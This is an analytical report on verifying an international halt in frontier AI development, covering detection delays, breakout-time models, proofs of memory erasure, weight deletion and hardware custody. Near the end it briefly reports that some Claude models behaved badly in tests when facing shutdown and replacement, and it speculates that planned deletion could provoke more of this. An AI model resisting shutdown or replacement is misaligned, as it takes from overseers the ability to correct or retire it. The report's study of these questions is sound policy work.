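Agreeing on what a failed check means is the least predictable step. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out, a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. Cheating becomes less risky if inspectors accept malfunction as an excuse, but if they treat every fault as cheating, false alarms will soon destroy the halt agreement.

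Governments can spend years on this step even when the evidence is easy to see. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and the United States soon called it a breach of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In 1988 American negotiators still had instructions to seek Soviet agreement to dismantle it, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989. The delay did little military harm because the radar was still unfinished, but the other side would have less time to respond to an AI model that was already running.

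An agreement can shorten this step by treating obstruction as a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a breach of procedure, and that other parties could presume the refusal hides something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Inspectors who lost access to a data centre could then report a violation immediately, without having to prove what happened inside.

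### Declared and hidden sites

Baker and colleagues distinguish checking what a state declares from checking that it has left nothing out. The second task includes accounting for all the work done at known data centres and looking for unknown ones.

A complete halt is the easiest rule to check at a known site, because nothing there should be running. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with access could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat a verified shutdown in *How to Catch a GPU* as the fallback when other methods leave doubt. In such a shutdown, the owner turns the chips off and inspectors continuously check that they stay off.

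A halt on training alone is much harder to check, because the chips may keep running. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. They rated detecting and responding to an AI emergency as only a "maybe", even after five years. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect most technical methods to need years of development, but they think engineers could design and test one type of monitoring device in under two years and add it to existing chips.

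*Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way for an owner to prove that a declared cluster ran no undeclared work. But such methods usually aim to catch large projects. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a method that met their standard could still miss a two-day restart.

Inspectors do not know where to put their instruments if a site is hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection is much less reliable below that size. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study based on public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

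Public records reveal who owns AI chips more often than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but matched only 15 percent to particular sites. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a full search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

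Satellite images can also contradict an owner's declarations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found activity at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis that did not match company announcements. Harack and colleagues think such methods can show the broad outline of a rival's investment but are of limited use for learning what its computers do. The Institute for Progress (IFP) nevertheless recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute independently. These would still work if a rival expelled the inspectors.

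The table gives rough times for each step. Published work directly supports only the fast collection of signals at declared sites. The other times are inferences from the proposals above and from past arms control disputes.

| Step | Declared site under continuous monitoring | Hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | Minutes | Days to never |
| Someone collects it | Seconds to a day | Weeks to years |
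| Analysts explain it | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Officials agree that it is a violation | Days to months | Months to years |

Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the search for hidden sites only has to find chips that existed when the agreement began. Time helps this search in one respect, because investigators can keep looking for those chips year after year.

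### The response-window condition

An honest party can answer a violation in time only if

detection delay + response delay < breakout time

The response window is the breakout time minus the response delay. If the response takes longer than the breakout, even immediate detection cannot help.

Gan adds that a scheduled end to the halt limits the danger. If a cheater needs eight months to catch up and the halt has four months left, the honest side restarts on schedule while still in the lead, even if it never notices the violation.

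In a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection – What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the ability to detect violations does not deter them by itself. A state must also expect that the response to a violation would leave it worse off than if it had complied. So a government considering an arms agreement has to ask both whether it could detect a violation and whether it would be willing and able to respond.

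Albert Wohlstetter, another American strategist, warned in "Spreading the Bomb Without Quite Breaking the Rules" (*Foreign Policy*, 1976) that a state with civilian nuclear power could lawfully accumulate separated plutonium until it was very close to a bomb. Inspectors might then report a diversion promptly and still not give *timely warning*, meaning enough notice for others to act. The IAEA's timeliness goals respond to the same concern. Storing model weights beside idle chips creates a similar problem.

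By the late Cold War, debates about verification normally included how to respond to violations. The Heritage Foundation argued in *The Verification Issue* that Washington should judge any new treaty partly by the military significance of possible violations and by whether Congress was able and willing to respond. The 1989 START assessment took a similar view. An AI agreement that specifies sensors and inspections but no response would leave out part of what these writers thought verification required. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis does not go beyond detection.

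### If findings arrive once a month

Suppose that inspectors at a known site produce a finding at random, on average once a month while a violation continues. If each moment is as likely as any other to bring a finding, the chance of none during a period of *t* months is

e^(−t)

where e is about 2.718. Two days are about 0.067 of a month, so a two-day restart has a 94 percent chance of finishing before anyone notices. The chance of escaping notice is 37 percent for one month and 5 percent for three. For a 12-month breakout it is about one in 160,000.

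The same inspectors look for both a restart and a breakout, and the breakout is easier to catch only because it lasts longer. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a restart within two days, inspectors would need about 35 findings a month instead of one. That is more than one a day, which in practice requires continuous monitoring.

Missing the restart itself may not matter much. A model that is running again after two days keeps producing signals, and on average the violation is detected a month after it began. At the pace before the halt, a month's progress would not close a six-month lag. The danger is greater if the old model can do serious harm within days, for example in a cyberattack. Detection would then come too late to prevent the harm, and the agreement would have to rely on slowing the restart.

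A slow response makes it much more likely that a restart is found too late. If the response takes three months, a 12-month breakout leaves nine months to detect the restart, and the chance of no finding in that time is about one in 8,000. If breakout takes only four months, one month is left and the chance rises to 37 percent.

### If nobody knows where the site is

Assuming that inspectors would find a hidden site in a month on average is far too optimistic. The table shows the results if they need an average of two or five years. Its last column uses the earlier estimate that a secret project would need five and a half years to make up a six-month lag.

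| Average wait for a finding | Two-day restart unnoticed | 12-month breakout unnoticed | 66-month breakout unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | Less than 0.001% | Practically never |
| 2 years | 99.7% | 61% | 6% |
| 5 years | 99.9% | 82% | 33% |

With a two-year wait, a 12-month breakout would probably succeed unseen, while the 66-month breakout would probably fail because inspectors would have much more time to find it. A smaller project is harder to find but takes longer to finish.

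These odds assume that every hidden site will eventually be detected, which may be false. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a site produces no signal that outsiders can collect. If detecting the other sites takes two years on average, the chance of a 66-month breakout going unnoticed rises from 6 to about 34 percent. More years of searching by the same methods would not bring it below 30 percent, so a different type of evidence, such as a whistleblower, might help more than another satellite.

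### Gan's model of catching up

Gan's model combines the time a cheater needs with each side's reasons to cheat or comply. It starts with a follower that secretly resumes work while the leader remains halted. Each month, the follower closes a fixed amount of the gap through its own research and a fixed share of what remains through diffusion from the leader. If the follower's own research speed stays constant, the catch-up time is

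T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

where G is the initial gap, a is the amount closed by the follower's own research each month, δ is the share closed by diffusion each month, and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio δG ÷ a compares progress from the two sources at the start.

With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, this ratio has to be about 3.9, so diffusion provides roughly 80 percent of the follower's initial progress, close to the full model's 81 percent. The result is sensitive to the lag, which nobody knows well. The AI Futures Project put it at between four and eight months. With the catch-up time kept at 12 months, the simple formula gives a diffusion share of 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag.

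During the halt, neither side's best model improves, but the stock of chips doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so the follower's own research speed with a model of given ability doubles every year, but diffusion does not speed up. The compute overhang therefore reduces the catch-up time from 12 months at the start of the halt to 5.74 months after two years. The response window is the catch-up time minus the leader's response delay. In Gan's main example, the leader can restart at once, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

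### How much monitoring deters cheating?

Gan then assigns each country a value for every outcome. Survival is worth 1, and complete control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two countries would expect to split evenly in a race or under an agreement. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

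| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A cheater that escapes detection gets 3.2, which is 0.7 more than by complying. If the other side finds out in time and restarts, both countries are in a race and the cheater gets 1.0, which is 1.5 less. The possible loss is about twice the possible gain, so a modest chance of detection is enough to deter. At 32 percent the two options are equal:

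0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

Gan calculates the monitoring rate that gives this chance using the same random process as the monthly example. The rate must be at least 0.383 divided by the response window in months. With the initial 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. After two years the window is less than half as long, so monitoring has to produce findings about twice as often.

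Monitoring also burdens both countries, and neither will accept a burden larger than its gain from the agreement. That gain is 1.5, the difference between a country's payoffs under mutual compliance and in a race. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate of findings, so the highest rate they will accept is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month (one every 18 months). At that rate, monitoring can deter a breakout only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

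| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Average wait for a finding that would deter (months) | Value of complying after paying for monitoring | Better than a race, worth 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. Before then, cooperation is possible but not certain, because racing is still the best choice for each country if it expects the other to race.

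### How the result changes between near equals

A follower with as much compute as the leader can rely on its own research instead of diffusion, so it does not slow down as the gap closes. If it starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it therefore takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and at Gan's assumed price the agreement cannot start.

If two countries have equally good models, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive, measuring it in months of full-speed progress at the start of the period. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible at the assumed price. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months.

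| Case | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Response takes one month | 11.0 | 14.8 |
| Response takes two months | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | Never |
| Diffusion provides 41 percent of the follower's initial progress | 7.6 | 2.5 |
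| Follower has the leader's compute but is six months behind | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal countries, nine-month lead decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Equal countries, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, 18-month lead decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

In the half-price case, after month 31.8 the planned 36-month pause has less time left than a cheater would need, so the scheduled restart protects the leader. But cheaper monitoring can also determine whether near equals reach an agreement at all. At half the price, the necessary window falls to 3.45 months, shorter than the 4.4 months the leader would have against a follower with equal compute.

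Adding one month to the response delay ends cooperation about four months earlier, because the window shrinks slowly and reaches the new, higher limit much sooner. If hardware growth doubles compute every three months instead of every six, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

The division of benefits also affects when cooperation ends. If the leader expects to get 55 percent of the control in a race, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to break out, so cooperation ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9. Gan's main example also assumes that the time a secret advance by the leader would take to become decisive stays at 12 months throughout the pause. If the leader's breakout also gets faster as compute grows, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

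Gan estimates that if both countries commit to joint safety research during the pause, the risk of catastrophe would fall by about a third and cooperation could extend to month 25.5. The research makes complying more valuable, so both countries will pay for more monitoring, but it does not slow a breakout.

### Which assumptions matter most?

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and different values change the result considerably. Increasing the value of control from 4 to 8, with everything else unchanged, raises the required chance of detection from 32 to 50 percent and ends cooperation at about month 11. Governments that believe advanced AI will decide who dominates the world would therefore need much better monitoring than the main example suggests.

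A 32 percent chance of detection is also a weak safeguard if deterrence fails. A government that cheats, perhaps because it misjudges the risk, would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. To reduce that to 10 percent, monitoring at the start would have to produce a finding every five months instead of every 31. At Gan's price, this would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

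Gan's price for monitoring may be far too high. At that price, the monitoring needed for deterrence uses up 57 percent of each country's gain at the start of the pause. Rodriguez and Cox give a much lower cost in notes for a podcast episode about the AI Futures Project's plan. The initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If the true price were a tenth of Gan's, the necessary window would be about three weeks, and cost would not end cooperation during a three-year pause. A 90 percent chance of detection would also be affordable, even after two years.

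Inspectors who can check a data centre may also learn military or commercial secrets, which governments may value far more than the sensors. Gan does not account for this risk. Harack and colleagues regard the conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements, so the low hardware estimate does not show that governments would accept inspections.

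The model also assumes that every finding is true and that everyone accepts it. Suppose instead that false alarms occur once a year and that a real violation would add a true finding every 31 months. If the leader initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance its rival is cheating, an alarm should raise that to only about 13 percent. Few governments would abandon an agreement on such weak evidence, and waiting for more would use up the response window.

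Gan also tests the main example with the higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather accept a rival's breakout than join a race, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous. Cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a lower estimate of 28 percent, the agreement offers too little benefit to justify monitoring beyond the first few days.

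The assumption that a follower could continue its whole programme in secret changes the practical conclusion most. The modelled follower has a full and growing stock of chips, yet monitoring that finds a violation only once every 31 months is enough to deter it. In reality, most of those chips would be in declared data centres, where inspectors could notice a large programme much sooner. Rodriguez and Cox report the planners' estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

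A truly hidden programme would be slower. If China hid a sixteenth of its compute, as in the earlier estimate, the secret project's own research would go a quarter as fast by Gan's rule. The simple formula gives a catch-up time of about 21 months instead of 12. This time would not shrink as the halt continued, because the project would get no new chips. With Gan's values, one finding every 55 months would be enough to deter the project. Investigators who needed two years on average to find the project would have a 58 percent chance of finding it before it caught up.

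Even 21 months probably underestimates the time a hidden project would need, because the formula assumes the follower can absorb the leader's knowledge without using any chips. The earlier estimate of five and a half years ignores diffusion, so the true figure may well be between the two. The shrinking window is therefore mainly a problem at declared sites, where the chips are more numerous and easier to monitor.

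At those sites, the response time could easily become the limiting factor. After a two-year pause with growing hardware, monitoring that produces one finding a month has a 0.3 percent chance of missing a violation for the full 5.74 months. If the response takes three months, the chance that the finding comes too late rises to about 6 percent. A six-month response would be too late even if inspectors reported the violation on the first day.

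## How much time would deleting the weights add?

An owner that deleted its weights but kept its data, software and 100,000 chips could probably retrain a model like most of this year's Claude models in about ten weeks. If it had lost the data and software too, it would need about six months. With the weights still on disk, the same owner could be running again in minutes to days, so *weight deletion* (erasing every copy of a model under an agreement) could add a useful delay. Inspectors can prove that particular machines are empty, but they can't prove that nobody has kept a copy elsewhere, and a single copy would let the owner restart without retraining.

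### Proving that a machine is empty

An inspector can't rely on a computer's own list of files, because the owner controls the software that produces the list. In a *proof of secure erasure*, the inspector instead makes the computer overwrite its whole memory with new data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. If the right answers come back fast enough, the computer must be storing the new data, which leaves no room for the old.

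The new data has to be hard to compress and slow to recreate. In the version by Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, the inspector can send a short random seed, from which the machine computes an entry for each location. The entries come from a *hash function*, a calculation whose result nobody can predict without doing it:

entry *n* = H(*n*, some of the entries before it)

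Each entry depends on others, so a machine that has deleted one must redo a long chain of calculations to get it back. The inspector therefore sets a deadline for each answer that allows time to look up an entry but not to recompute it.

The deadline also stops the machine from getting the answer from a distant computer. Most earlier methods required inspectors to disconnect the machine from every network during the test. Bursuc and colleagues prove that theirs works without this step, as long as outside help would arrive too late to meet the deadline.

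Inspectors need surprisingly few questions. If a cheater sets aside 10 percent of the memory to hide something, each question has a 10 percent chance of hitting a missing entry. The chance of surviving 71 questions is

0.9^71 ≈ 0.0006

or about one in 1,800. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, give a similar figure for a memory of eight kilobytes, where 71 rounds prove that the machine has overwritten 90 percent of it, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of being fooled. They tested seven such methods on three cheap microcontrollers, the largest with less than half a megabyte of memory, and the slower devices needed several seconds. A modern AI server has more than 30 million times as much to fill.

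### From 43 minutes to more than a day

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports the first tests of this method on AI hardware, a machine with Nvidia H200 chips. The machine's processor could compute about 41 million hashes a second, or about 41,000 within the one-millisecond deadline for answering. The engineers therefore arranged the entries so that a cheater would need at least 65,536 hashes to replace a missing entry.

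This security takes a lot of computation, because the machine computes most entries only to derive the ones it keeps. Filling 130 gigabytes as a single block would have required computing about 2,000 times as many entries as were stored, and would have taken 61 hours. The engineers instead divided the memory into many small blocks and filled them in parallel, which was much faster. From these results, they estimate that filling a GB200 compute tray, one server in a newer Nvidia rack, would take about 43 minutes if it had no disks.

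Disks take far longer to wipe. Amodo Design tested a drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged around 160 megabytes a second over the full terabyte. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk space could take more than 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might shorten this. Owners normally store weights on disks, so the disk time is what matters for deletion, but even a day per server is no obstacle when inspectors can wipe all the servers at once.

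All the machines would have to be wiped at once, because otherwise the owner could move the weights from a machine still waiting to one that had just passed. The owner could also spread a copy across all the servers. In a data centre with 25,000 servers, a one-terabyte model takes up only 40 megabytes on each. If each server has 15 terabytes of disk space, the copy fills 1/375,000 of the total. Inspectors would need about 1.7 million questions for a 99 percent chance of hitting it, but that is only about 70 per server.

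A harder problem is the memory that the test cannot cover. The machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the wipe, and Amodo Design hopes to keep these below one gigabyte. Across 25,000 servers, that would still leave about 25 terabytes untested, enough to hold 25 copies of the model, so inspectors would have to check the remaining software separately. Network switches also have memory. Bursuc and colleagues also caution that their method is not designed to prevent advanced forensic techniques from recovering old data.

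A complete halt allows a cruder method that avoids most of this. The owner turns off the power, which empties the working memory, and inspectors remove the disks and shred them. New disks cost little compared with the chips. Proofs of erasure are more useful at a data centre that stays in use. Amodo Design had this case in mind, and wants to combine the proofs with other checks to show that an owner has declared all the work its machines do.

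### Copies that nobody declares

Both methods clear a machine that inspectors already know about. But a model in service exists in many copies. Every group of chips that runs it has one, training leaves a series of saved versions, and backups and cloud partners may have more. Inspectors can work through a list of these places, but an owner who wants to cheat only has to leave one off. A drive holding the weights fits in a coat pocket and, when stored, uses no electricity and gives off no heat.

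Harack and colleagues list the unequal burden of proof for negative claims as a challenge in verifying AI agreements. Inspectors can disprove a claim of complete deletion by finding one surviving copy, but they can't prove it by finding empty disks, however many they check. The owner could also make the claim honestly and be wrong if a spy had copied the weights before the agreement.

Informers are the most likely way to find a hidden copy, but hiding a file takes far fewer people than hiding a data centre. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year. A data centre with 200 staff would then have a 13 percent chance of staying secret for one year, while five people with a drive would have a 61 percent chance of keeping it secret for ten years.

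Running a hidden copy of the weights takes chips. One well-equipped server is enough for a small team, so inspectors who had failed to find the drive holding the copy might also miss the server. They would be much more likely to notice if the owner tried to restore its full public service.

### What American regulators accepted as proof

Governments have already ordered companies to delete AI models, though not to slow AI development. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, introduced this penalty in 2019, when it told the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that came even partly from Facebook data it had gathered unlawfully. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces similar orders up to January 2025, including ones against Weight Watchers and the camera maker Ring. At the time of writing, no court had ruled on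 the remedy.

The clearest account of what counted as proof of deletion is in the FTC's order against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained face recognition models on its users' pictures. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete the models and swear in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. A year later the company had to submit a sworn compliance report. It also had to keep records, produce them within ten days of a request and allow interviews with any staff who agreed to them. The order did not require a technical examination of its computers. In January 2022 the company, renamed Paravision, confirmed the deletion in its own report, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

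Later FTC orders dealt with copies held by third parties. One required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete any algorithms they had developed from images of its customers, and to have its chief executive certify compliance every year. An AI agreement would need a similar requirement for copies held by cloud companies and contractors.

Some orders also contained exceptions that would undermine a halt. Ring did not have to delete a model if deletion was technically infeasible. Everalbum could keep anything the law required it to keep, including evidence for pending lawsuits. AI companies are in court over their training data, and the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles, so an exception for evidence might allow the best models to be kept.

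A sworn statement is reasonable proof when the executives who sign it could go to prison and have little to gain from keeping an old face recognition model. A government that hides its best AI model has much more to gain and doesn't have to fear prosecution. Although the FTC's orders are a good precedent for requiring deletion, they are a poor precedent for verifying that a government has deleted its weights.

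### How long would retraining take?

Suppose the deletion is complete. The owner then needs a *rebuild time*, the time it takes to replace what it has destroyed, before it can restart. For a training run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, this is at least

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days.

The figure of 10^26 is higher than many current models needed. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less, including some that advanced the frontier. The total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as backslashN notes in a web forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

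The strongest models probably took more operations to train. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests about 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for the larger model whose training the company has postponed to January 2027. Both figures are an outsider's guesses.

| Chips | 10^26 operations | 3 × 10^26 operations | 1.5 × 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
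| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 87 days | 14 months |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 9 days | 6 weeks |

Better methods shorten these times. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that pace, the 29-day run would take about five days after one year and less than a day after two. Banning research during the halt would slow this progress and help preserve the delay that deletion creates.

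A low compute requirement also makes secret retraining easier. backslashN calls Kaplan's figure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because small, unmonitored groups of chips could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. On Nesov's figures, improved methods could reduce the compute needed to train a model like Fable 5.0 to about 10^26 operations, but a stronger model would still take more. A site with 10,000 chips, which a state might be able to hide, would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations.

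Besides the main run, the owner has to prepare the training data, repeat whatever fails, and then train the model further and test it. The table gives rough estimates for 100,000 chips if the data and software are intact and if both are gone. Nobody has published measurements of these steps for a frontier model.

| Step | Data and software kept | Data and software deleted too |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data and software | 1 week | 2 months |
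| Training run of 10^26 operations | 29 days | 29 days |
| Failed or repeated work | 6 days | 15 days |
| Extra time for later training and tests | 1 month | 3 months |
| Total | About 10 weeks | About 6 months |

The 29 days already include the computing for later training. The extra time is for work that more chips would barely speed up, such as waiting for a model to finish long practice tasks, finding out why it misbehaves and deciding what to change. The first total would therefore fall only to about six weeks with a million chips, though it would rise to more than a year with 10,000.

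Rebuilding a model is quicker than building it the first time because the staff already know what worked and can skip most of the experiments. To get the longer delay, an agreement would have to cover training data, software and the records of past runs as well as the weights. All three are about as easy to hide as the weights. A training set of 50 trillion *tokens* (pieces of words, each about four characters long) takes up about 200 terabytes, which fits on a few dozen large drives.

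### A delay for both sides

Ten weeks of training on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than loading a file. If inspectors make a finding once a month on average, a ten-week rebuild has about a 9 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, against 94 percent for a two-day restart. If an old model could do serious harm within days of being switched on, deleting its weights would also delay that harm.

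Deleting the weights helps less at a hidden site. If a search takes two years on average, a rebuild on 10,000 chips has nearly a 60 percent chance of finishing before anyone finds the site.

The time that deletion adds to the response window depends on how the honest side responds. In Gan's main scenario, the follower needs 5.74 months to catch up two years into a pause. If the honest side responds with sanctions that take three months to work, inspectors have about two and a half months to detect the violation. If the follower must first spend ten weeks rebuilding its model, inspectors have about five months. But if the honest side responds by resuming its own programme, as Gan assumes, and both sides have deleted their weights, the honest side also needs ten weeks to rebuild, which cancels out the extra time.

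In the worst case, only the honest side deletes its weights. The cheater can then restore its model within hours from a drive kept in a safe, while its rival spends ten weeks or more retraining. If both sides had kept their weights, the rival could also have restarted within hours.

### Published models and imitation

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so deletion cannot set a state back further than the best of these *open-weight models*. According to one estimate from September 2026, open-weight models were six to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

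An owner that had deleted its own model could start from a published one and skip pre-training, often the longest stage. Later training can add a lot. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Test conditions varied, so the exact differences are uncertain. Even so, a company with good later training could probably close part of the gap between the published model and its deleted one in less than the ten weeks that a full rebuild takes.

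Imitation further reduces the time that deleting the weights would add. In *distillation*, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. They could still use saved answers after the stronger model is switched off. A trillion tokens of these answers take up about four terabytes, and the model's customers may have collected some of them. Saved answers would remain after the weights were deleted, so an agreement would have to cover them too, and inspectors would find them as hard to trace as the weights.

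Deleting weights would set back the leading state most. It would lose its whole lead over the published models, while a state whose best model is no better than a published one would lose almost nothing. An agreement could ban new publications, which would stop the published models from getting better, but it could not make the existing ones unavailable.

### A pause defined by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026, written ahead of a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, makes deleting weights central to a pause. It starts with a breakout time, as the Iran deal did, and bases the permitted models and number of chips on that time. Most plans for a pause instead limit training compute or freeze models at their present level.

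The target for breakout time is at least two to three years. Breakout time ends when a skilled and well-funded team has AI that can improve itself without human help or carry out attacks with biological weapons. The author wants to be confident that the real breakout time is at least one year, long enough for slow institutions to react, and triples the target because estimates for AI are so uncertain. Each model speeds up work on the next, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model takes less time than the fifth before it. A model that is harmless in itself may therefore be too close to a dangerous one to keep.

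The author believes AI is only one to two years from fully improving itself, which is shorter than the target breakout time. The proposal therefore calls for destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. A lower limit on chips is another way to reach the same breakout time. As an illustration, the author suggests that keeping GPT-6 might require a chip limit half as high as keeping the weaker Fable 5.0 would. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the list of models to destroy would be longer now.

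The proposal's main strength is that it ties the limit to the time other governments need. But by its own figures, deleting the weights would not add enough time. If the threshold is 12 to 24 months away and published models are six to eight months behind, going back to their level gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months. That reaches the lower end of the target only if progress is fairly slow, and it never reaches three years. Limits on chips would have to add the remaining time.

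The proposal would also lower the limit during the pause. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, for example, the authority in charge might order the best permitted model destroyed and fall back on the one before. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves sixfold a year, which is 20 percent about every five weeks. The authority would soon run out of models to destroy unless the pause also stopped most research into better methods.

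### Reasons to keep the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Among its reasons were that some users value particular models, that researchers may want to study old ones, and that models might have morally relevant interests. It also cited safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced being shut down and replaced. A treaty could override the company's commitment, but a plan to delete a model's weights permanently might provoke more of this behaviour while the model was still running.

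Safety research is the strongest practical reason to keep the weights. OpenAI encrypted the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in instead of erasing it, so its researchers could still find out why the model had acted as it did. A retrained model could not reliably replace it, because a new run produces different weights and may not reproduce the same fault. Gan's finding that joint safety research could prolong cooperation also assumes that researchers have models to study. They could use published models for some of this work, but those may not have the faults that appear only in the most capable systems.

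Deletion also destroys a useful model. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the 29-day training run would cost about $140 million, which a large AI company can afford. The greater loss is the months without a service that stored weights could have restored within days. Wilf-Townsend makes a related objection to the FTC's orders, which can require a company to destroy an entire model because of a small amount of unlawful data, even if the model is valuable and the data contributed little to it. Wilf-Townsend would have courts weigh the owner's guilt, the hardship to each side and the milder remedies available.

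A milder option than deleting all the weights would be to delete every known copy but one, encrypt that copy and split the key between the parties. Researchers could study the model if every party agreed, and the owner could recover it without retraining if the parties jointly ended the agreement. An owner that broke out alone would still need ten weeks or more to rebuild the model, unless it had hidden another copy.

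## How much time would control of the hardware add?

Control of the hardware could add almost no time or more than a decade, depending on how far it goes. *Hardware custody* is any arrangement that stops an owner from using AI chips without another party's knowledge or consent. Seals and cameras give a warning but hardly slow a restart. Locks, storage abroad and destruction can force the owner to find new chips, which takes months if chip factories still work and years if not. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) divides such measures into controls on where AI hardware goes and changes to how manufacturers design it.

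### From seals to storage abroad

The data centre in the earlier examples has 100,000 chips in 25,000 servers. If it had been off for a year and its owner had kept the weights, restoring full service would take three days to two weeks. Seals and cameras wouldn't lengthen that, because anyone can cut a seal in seconds, but they would speed up detection. A live camera would show a broken seal within minutes, whereas a recording that inspectors collect once a month could show it weeks too late. The equipment is already familiar from nuclear sites, where the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues.

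Removing the network delays the return to full service by three weeks to three months, though one server could run a copy of the model within days. Resident inspectors would almost certainly notice a delivery of 100,000 cables, but they might overlook one server.

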